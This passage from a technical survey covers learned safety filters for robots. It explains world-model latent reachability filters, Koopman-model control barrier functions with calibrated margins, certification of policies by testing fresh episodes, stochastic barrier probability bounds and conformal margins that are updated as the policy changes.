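The method uses a world model made of two neural networks. One compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and the other predicts how z changes with each action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is positive for safe scenes and negative for failures. Reinforcement learning then estimates V(z), the lowest future value of ℓ under the safest possible policy, as in the previous section. This training takes place inside the world model, so it causes no further failures on the real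 robot. At run time, the filter lets the policy act while V is positive and otherwise switches to the action with the highest predicted V.

Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an imitation policy alone. On a real Franka arm, the filter corrected a human operator who would have spilled a bag of Skittles, made a poor imitation policy safer, and didn't interfere with a good one. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the approach to let users specify the hazard at run time with an image.

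Even an exact solution for V would guarantee safety only in the world model, not in the kitchen. Nakamura and colleagues write that the robot can only be guaranteed to try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". In practice V is also an approximation, because the latent state has hundreds of dimensions (544 in one test) and the learning algorithm uses a discount factor, which can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable.

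The latent representation can also lose the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines cases in which a safe and an unsafe state share the same latent state. If 100 situations share a latent state and 5 of them lead to a spill, the filter has to block all 100 or allow all 100, including those 5. Improving V can't fix this, because its input no longer contains the difference. Adding safety labels when training the image encoder, or training a separate encoder on them, may preserve more of this information.

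A world model's predictions are least reliable in situations unlike its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the model can wrongly predict a harmless outcome in such situations, so the filter approves an action that leads to failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) includes an option to require V to stay above a positive threshold, which makes the filter switch earlier. This helps only if the error in V is smaller than the threshold.

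A classifier is also a poor basis for a barrier function. Suppose ℓ is 1 for every safe image and −1 for every failure. V is then 1 wherever a failure is still avoidable, however narrowly. Because V doesn't fall until the last moment, the barrier condition can't slow the robot gradually. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proves that a smooth V requires a smooth ℓ, which a yes-or-no classifier doesn't provide. In its open-bag example, a filter that intervened only at the last moment prevented the spill but also stopped the diffusion policy from lifting the bag.

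## Measuring and certifying what a filter delivers

A safety proof covers the filter's model plus whatever error the margin absorbs, so the size of the error in the states that the finished policy visits matters. Kushwaha and Biron measured this error for filters with learned models on ten simulated tasks. In six safe-control tasks, the policy balances a pole on a cart or flies a quadrotor in two or three dimensions, either holding a position or following a path. In two locomotion tasks, Walker and HalfCheetah, a running robot has to stay under a speed limit. In the last two, a small vehicle has to stay between walls.

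### A linear model with more variables

Some nonlinear systems become linear if we add variables. Suppose x shrinks by 10% per step and a second variable, y, follows y_{t+1} = 0.5y_t + x_t². The system becomes exactly linear if we add w = x² as a third variable, because w_{t+1} = 0.81w_t and y_{t+1} = 0.5y_t + w_t.

A Koopman model, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, applies this idea to recorded data. Kushwaha and Biron extend the state to a longer list z, which contains the original variables, a constant and up to 256 bump-shaped functions of the state. Least squares then finds the matrices A and B that best fit

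z_{t+1} ≈ Az_t + Bu_t.

With a finite list, the model is usually only approximate. But a limit on altitude or position is linear in z, so h = cᵀz + d, and the discrete-time barrier condition is linear in the action:

cᵀ(Az + Bu) + d ≥ (1 − γ)h + ρ.

The filter remains a quadratic program, and the margin ρ must cover the error in the predicted h. The usual choice of ρ is the value that 95% of the errors on held-out recordings stay within.

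If the filter needs no slack and the next error is within the margin, h at the next step is guaranteed to be at least (1 − γ)h, but this guarantee covers only one step. If the risks are added up over an episode of 500 steps with eight barriers, keeping the total below 5% would require a margin that covers all but one error in 80,000. Setting that margin would take a sample of about 80,000 errors, and Kushwaha and Biron's samples were smaller than that on every safe-control task.

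### Why 95% margins covered as little as 3%

On new episodes from the policy that collected the data, the margins covered 94 to 96% of the errors, as intended. On policies trained later, coverage fell as low as 3% on the two-dimensional quadrotor and 0.2% on HalfCheetah. Coverage was lower for policies whose actions differed more from the collecting policy's actions in the same states.

The cause was too little independent variation in the recorded actions. The collecting policy's actions had a spread of about 0.11 in normalised units, and the added noise had a standard deviation of only 0.02, so about (0.02/0.11)² = 3% of the variance was independent of the state. A fit to such data can't separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state, just as the wall robot's data couldn't separate a from b.

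On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the estimated effects of the four rotors on vertical velocity were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last error reverses the effect's sign (a true effect of 1 becomes −1.38), so in the model, speeding up that rotor pushes the quadrotor down. A filter using this model responds to low altitude partly by slowing that rotor. These errors did not show up in the calibration data because the fit had attributed part of the actions' effect to the state, which kept predictions accurate for the actions of the policy that collected the data.

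Kushwaha and Biron then raised the noise to 0.3, and the rotor errors shrank to between −25% and +12% in three dimensions and to 0.1% in two. The table shows the percentage of errors within the margin for the median and worst policies. It omits the cart because the cart's data came from fully random actions from the start.

| Task | Weak noise: median | Worst | Strong noise: median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
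| Quadrotor 2D, hold position | 72 | 3 | 96 | 18 |
| Quadrotor 2D, follow path | 54 | 18 | 88 | 39 |
| Quadrotor 3D, hold position | 80 | 10 | 96 | 85 |
| Quadrotor 3D, follow path | 31 | 15 | 93 | 78 |
| Walker | 23 | 7 | 64 | 29 |
| HalfCheetah | 18 | 0 | 53 | 2 |

The strong noise also made episodes more likely to go out of control, which could cause a crash on a real quadrotor. In one such episode, the quadrotor turned past 180 degrees and the recorded angle jumped by almost a full circle. That one data point distorted the whole fit until Kushwaha and Biron corrected for the jump.

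A larger margin was no substitute for better data. Keeping the poor model and recalibrating the margin on the new policy's own flights restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. The authority ratio, which is the largest correction to h that the actuators can make in one step divided by the margin, shows whether a margin is within the actuators' limits. It fell to 0.71 in one case, so the motors could not make a correction as large as the margin in one step.

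On the running robots, even strong noise left coverage far below 95%, probably because the model captures contact with the ground poorly. For these robots, Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin throughout training. Each error larger than the margin raises it by 0.95 of a small step, and each error within the margin lowers it by 0.05 of that step, so the margin settles where it covers 95% of recent errors. Walker broke the speed limit on 31.9% of steps with a fixed margin and on 2.4% with the adjusted one. For HalfCheetah, the figures were 72.3% and 0.0%.

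### When a missed error does harm

Coverage, the share of errors that fall within the margin, is a poor measure of safety on its own. As with the error band in RL-CBF, an error outside the margin matters only if the action barely satisfies the barrier condition. With the improved models, the quadrotors were close to the limit of the condition on at most 3% of steps. The margins covered at least 92% of errors on those steps, so the condition failed on no more than 0.1% of all steps. Walker was close to the limit on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%, because their barrier is a speed limit and running faster earns more reward. Coverage on those steps was 97% and 95%, similar to the quadrotors' 92 to 96%, yet the condition failed on 1.9% and 4.8% of all steps.

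### What the filter protected

The main method trains soft actor-critic (SAC) with the filter in the environment and the penalty on corrections described earlier. The table compares it with plain SAC and with SAC plus a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training adjusts to keep violations below 1% of steps. A constraint is encoded if it has a barrier in the filter. Each figure is averaged over five trained policies, with 50 episodes each.

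| Task | Episodes breaking an encoded constraint: filter / plain / multiplier | Steps breaking any constraint: filter / plain / multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cart, hold position | 0 / 32.4 / 3.6% | 0 / 1.5 / 0.1% |
| Cart, follow path | 0 / 58.0 / 9.6% | 0 / 5.3 / 0.3% |
| Quadrotor 2D, hold position | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Quadrotor 2D, follow path | 0 / 39.2 / 0.8% | 0 / 6.3 / 0% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hold position | 0 / 2.8 / 0% | 6.3 / 7.0 / 0% |
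| Quadrotor 3D, follow path | 0 / 2.0 / 0% | 12.6 / 12.2 / 0% |

No episode with the filter broke an encoded constraint. The cart and the two-dimensional path task are the best evidence for the filter, because plain SAC often failed there. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, even plain SAC rarely broke the encoded constraints.

The same quadrotor broke other constraints about as often with the filter as without it. For the path task, the filter encoded only a minimum altitude, while the benchmark also limits velocities, angles and rotation rates. Adding barriers on yaw and pitch reduced the share of steps with a violation from 12.6% to 8.1%, but with a barrier on forward velocity, 21% of episodes broke an encoded constraint.

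Adding a Lagrange multiplier to the filtered learner removed the remaining violations and most of its reward advantage over SAC with a multiplier. On the path task, the filtered learner's reward fell from 213 to 204, the same as that baseline's. The extra reward apparently came from breaking limits that the filter didn't encode.

The filter's protection also depended on the learning algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead of SAC, 6% of episodes on both three-dimensional tasks broke an encoded constraint despite the filter.

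### Failures that a more accurate model didn't prevent

Kushwaha and Biron also changed the simulated machines without adjusting the filter to match. Under a constant downward force equal to 3% of its weight, the quadrotor never violated an encoded constraint. With 5% more mass, it fell below the minimum altitude in every three-dimensional episode. Its thrust can vary by only 10% above or below what hovering normally requires, so the extra mass used up half of the thrust available above that level.

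One test checked whether the learned model caused the failures by replacing it with the benchmark's own physical model, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier quadrotor still failed in every episode. The physical model was exact only for the original mass, so the test doesn't show how a filter with the correct mass would perform. But when the quadrotor was 5% lighter and had to hold its position, the physical model reduced unsafe episodes from 26% to 4%.

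In one of the navigation tasks, the filter failed even though the machine was unchanged. The vehicle drives along a corridor and can push only in the direction it faces, so it must turn before it can push away from a wall. The filter checks only the next step, so it can't plan this manoeuvre. It needed slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16% for SAC with a multiplier. In the other navigation task, where the vehicle circles inside a square, the filtered learner had no unsafe episodes.

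The authority ratio, computed before training, was 0.91 in the corridor and 1.38 in the square. Kushwaha and Biron treat any value below 2 as a warning, so both tasks fell in the warning range, even though the filter worked in one of them. Like the braking car, the vehicle in the corridor needs a barrier that accounts for the whole evasive manoeuvre.

### Certifying the policy and filter together

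The right margin depends on the policy's behaviour, and the margin in turn changes that behaviour. Kushwaha and Biron get around this by testing the finished policy and filter as one system:

1. Before any test, fix the acceptable risk of an unsafe episode, the confidence level, the number of episodes and a list of margins. Their list was 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the existing margin.
2. Run fresh episodes with the first margin on the list and count the unsafe ones.
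3. Compute how likely a system with exactly the acceptable risk would be to have that few unsafe episodes or fewer. If this probability is at most 5%, the margin passes with 95% confidence.
4. Repeat with the next margin and new episodes. Stop at the first failure and keep the last margin that passed.

A system with a 5% risk of failure per episode would get through n episodes without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 episodes and 4.8% for 59, so 59 failure-free episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. For a risk of 0.1%, the probability is 0.999ⁿ, and the test takes 2,995 failure-free episodes, or about 50 hours of operation at one minute each. For a risk of one in a million, it takes about three million episodes.

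With more episodes, the test can allow some failures. Kushwaha and Biron ran 300 episodes per margin, which allows up to eight unsafe episodes at a risk limit of 5%. A policy with a true risk of 3% would still fail this test slightly more than half the time.

Trying several margins doesn't weaken the confidence level. The procedure can issue a false certificate only if it passes the earliest margin on the list whose risk is too high. Because the test uses new episodes, the probability of that is at most 5%. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, the barrier or the slack.

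### What the certificates cost

Of the 80 filtered policies for the safe-control and locomotion tasks, 68 were certified at a 5% risk level. Each certified policy was run for 200 more episodes, and the worst was unsafe in 4% of them.

On the cart and the quadrotors, all the SAC policies passed even with a margin of zero, and their reward hardly changed. The quadrotor policies were nearly safe with the filter switched off, so training contributed more to their certification than the filter did. The cart policies needed the filter, because 15 to 30% of their episodes were unsafe without it.

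On Walker, the safety result depends heavily on whether violations are counted by step or by episode. With the filter on, the robot broke the speed limit on only 2.4% of steps, but these steps were spread over 80% of episodes. The share of unsafe episodes was also 80% with the filter off. Margins two to four times larger reduced it to 0.1%, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly. On HalfCheetah, the return fell from 2,710 to 1,878.

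On these tasks, training with a penalty for speeding could earn a certificate with less loss of return than adding a filter. Eight of ten policies that SAC had trained with a simple penalty passed without any filter, with an average return of 2,716 over the two robots. The filter was more useful as an addition to policies that would otherwise fail. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed as they were and 114 passed with one added. The plain SAC runners were among those that needed the filter, and it reduced their average return from 7,267 to 543.

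The order of the list can also decide the result. On the cart, the largest margin made the barrier conditions impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed the first test and the procedure stopped. Kushwaha and Biron then drew up a second list that started at the existing margin, and all the policies passed. Because they chose the second list after seeing the first fail, the chance of a false certificate there is up to 10%.

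A certificate applies to one fixed policy, one environment and one distribution of starting states. Kushwaha and Biron also ran the test with a randomly chosen disturbance in each episode, including the 5% heavier quadrotor, and 19 of 20 quadrotor policies passed. In three dimensions this test required larger margins, and with them between 0 and 16% of the heavier quadrotor's episodes were unsafe, instead of all of them. The motors had therefore been strong enough, and the original margin had been too small. But a policy can be certified for a mixture of conditions and still be dangerous in one of them. With six equally likely conditions, the average risk is only 5% if one condition has a 30% risk and the others have none.

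### Claims that didn't survive an audit

The study replaces two earlier versions. Kushwaha and Biron audited both and then repeated them in full. They found that the benchmark had ignored their settings for the quadrotor's starting states without warning. About a third of the two-dimensional episodes and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones had started outside the permitted angles. The default three-dimensional path also required speeds above the limit on 41% of its steps.

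Under these faulty conditions, the earlier versions reported 96.8% fewer violations on quadrotor path following. They also reported no violations on the cart, but the corrected evaluation of the earlier PPO learner found violations on about 14% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron also withdrew their claim that the method gave formal safety at every step with no loss of performance. Their earlier theorems assumed that errors under the trained policy would follow the same distribution as errors in the calibration data, which the coverage measurements disprove. The corrected results are still limited to simulation.

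### Probability bounds for random disturbances

A certificate from test episodes doesn't require a description of the disturbances, but if we have one, we can bound the probability of failure before running anything. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson et al., 2023) does this for noise that has no maximum size, such as Gaussian noise.

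No controller can keep a system in a bounded set forever under such noise. Suppose a robot's next position is its action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the safe positions lie between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, 0, the robot has a 32% probability of leaving the set at each step. The bound therefore covers a limited number of steps, K.

Like the humanoid filter SHIELD, theirs enforces the barrier condition on average, E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ α·h(x_k). Let M be the largest value h can take, and define

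W_k = M/α^K − h(x_k)/α^k.

Up to step K, W is never negative, and the barrier condition ensures that it doesn't rise on average. If h turns negative, W exceeds M/α^K. Ville's inequality limits how often this can happen. For a nonnegative quantity that doesn't rise on average, the probability of ever exceeding a level is at most its starting value divided by that level. Hence

P(leaving the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − α^K·h(x₀)/M.

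For a system that starts at the safest point with α = 0.999, the bound on the probability of failure is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. The formula doesn't include the size of the noise, so the bound is the same for a slight tremor and a strong gust, as long as the average condition holds. Cosner and colleagues found that the bound was often far above the failure rates in their simulations.

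The average condition is also easy to get wrong, because most filters evaluate h at the expected next state instead of computing the expected value of h. For a robot on a path 1 m wide, let h = 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line. If random steps give y a variance of s², the expected h is lower than h at the expected position by exactly s². Cosner and colleagues subtract a term for this difference. In 50 simulated walks of a four-legged robot along such a path, the corrected filter had fewer and smaller violations than an ordinary one.

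*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) derives a later bound that accounts for the size of the noise, and SHIELD uses this bound. It comes from Freedman's inequality, which, unlike Ville's, does not require h to have a maximum. An example is the system h_{k+1} = 0.99h_k + d, where the noise d averages zero, never exceeds 1 in size and has a standard deviation of at most 1/3. A worst-case analysis, as in input-to-state safety, allows h to fall to −100, because the noise could push in the same direction at every step. The new bound gives at most a 2% chance that h, starting at 0, falls below −20 within 100 steps.

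A filter can also limit the risk at each step separately. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires the barrier condition to hold with probability 1 − δ at every step, so the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^H. To keep the total risk below 5% over 1,000 steps, δ has to be about 0.005%. If the filter knows only the mean and variance of the next value of h, it must keep the mean about 140 standard deviations above the required value. If the noise is Gaussian, 3.9 standard deviations are enough. Mestres and colleagues also derived conditions that use recorded noise samples, and they tested their filters on a real four-legged robot.

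### Conformal margins when the policy changes

Conformal prediction sets a margin from data without a formula for the noise. One way to cover a whole run is to record the largest model error in each of 200 runs and use the 181st smallest of these values as the margin. The largest error in a new run will exceed this margin with a probability of at most 10%, provided the new run comes from the same process as the recorded ones. But using the margin changes how the filter acts, and so changes the process.

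*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The model is ẋ = u, the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. The calibration runs use u = −0.3, which actually increases x, so every run is safe. The largest errors in these runs give a margin of 1.34. In the model, a positive action moves the system away from the boundary, so with this margin and α = 0.5 per second, the filter chooses an action of at least 0.84 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Such an action actually reduces x, and every run that starts in this range leaves the safe set within two seconds. As with the quadrotor's rotor, the model has the wrong sign, so a larger margin makes the filter push the system harder toward the boundary.

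Their remedy is to change the margin in stages and allow for the effect of each change. Suppose that changing the margin by one unit changes the largest error in a run by at most κ. If the current margin is r and the latest runs give a conformal bound q, the next margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For r = 1, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is 0.85. The extra 0.05 covers the change in behaviour that the new margin causes. With high confidence in the calibration data, the next policy then stays safe with the chosen probability if h is a valid barrier with the new margin.

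The margins provably settle near a fixed value if κ is below 1/3, but the formula for κ grows exponentially with the length of a run. The explicit update rule requires κ below 1, so it doesn't apply to the wrong-sign example, where κ is at least 2.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles and a target coverage of 90%. Without a margin, 74% of runs ended in a collision. A margin calibrated only once covered the error in 67% of runs, recalibrating without the extra term covered it in 87%, and the full method covered it in 99.8%. All three margins kept every run safe, so the test confirms the method's coverage but doesn't show that the better coverage prevented any collisions.

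In the quadcopter simulation, a larger margin made the quadcopter brake harder in front of obstacles, which increased the model error because the model left out damping. With the margin calibrated once, the quadcopter got stuck on the way to its goal. Repeated updates reduced the margin enough for it to get through safely.

Conformal methods can also adjust filters that switch to a safe policy when a learned safety score falls too low. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) sets the switching threshold with conformal prediction, then verifies the system again under the resulting behaviour, much like the test with fresh episodes. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adapt the filter's uncertainty estimate while the system runs. In simulation, this led to fewer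 violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations. They call the result a soft guarantee. These adaptive methods control the share of wrong predictions over a long run, but a single wrong prediction can cause a crash.
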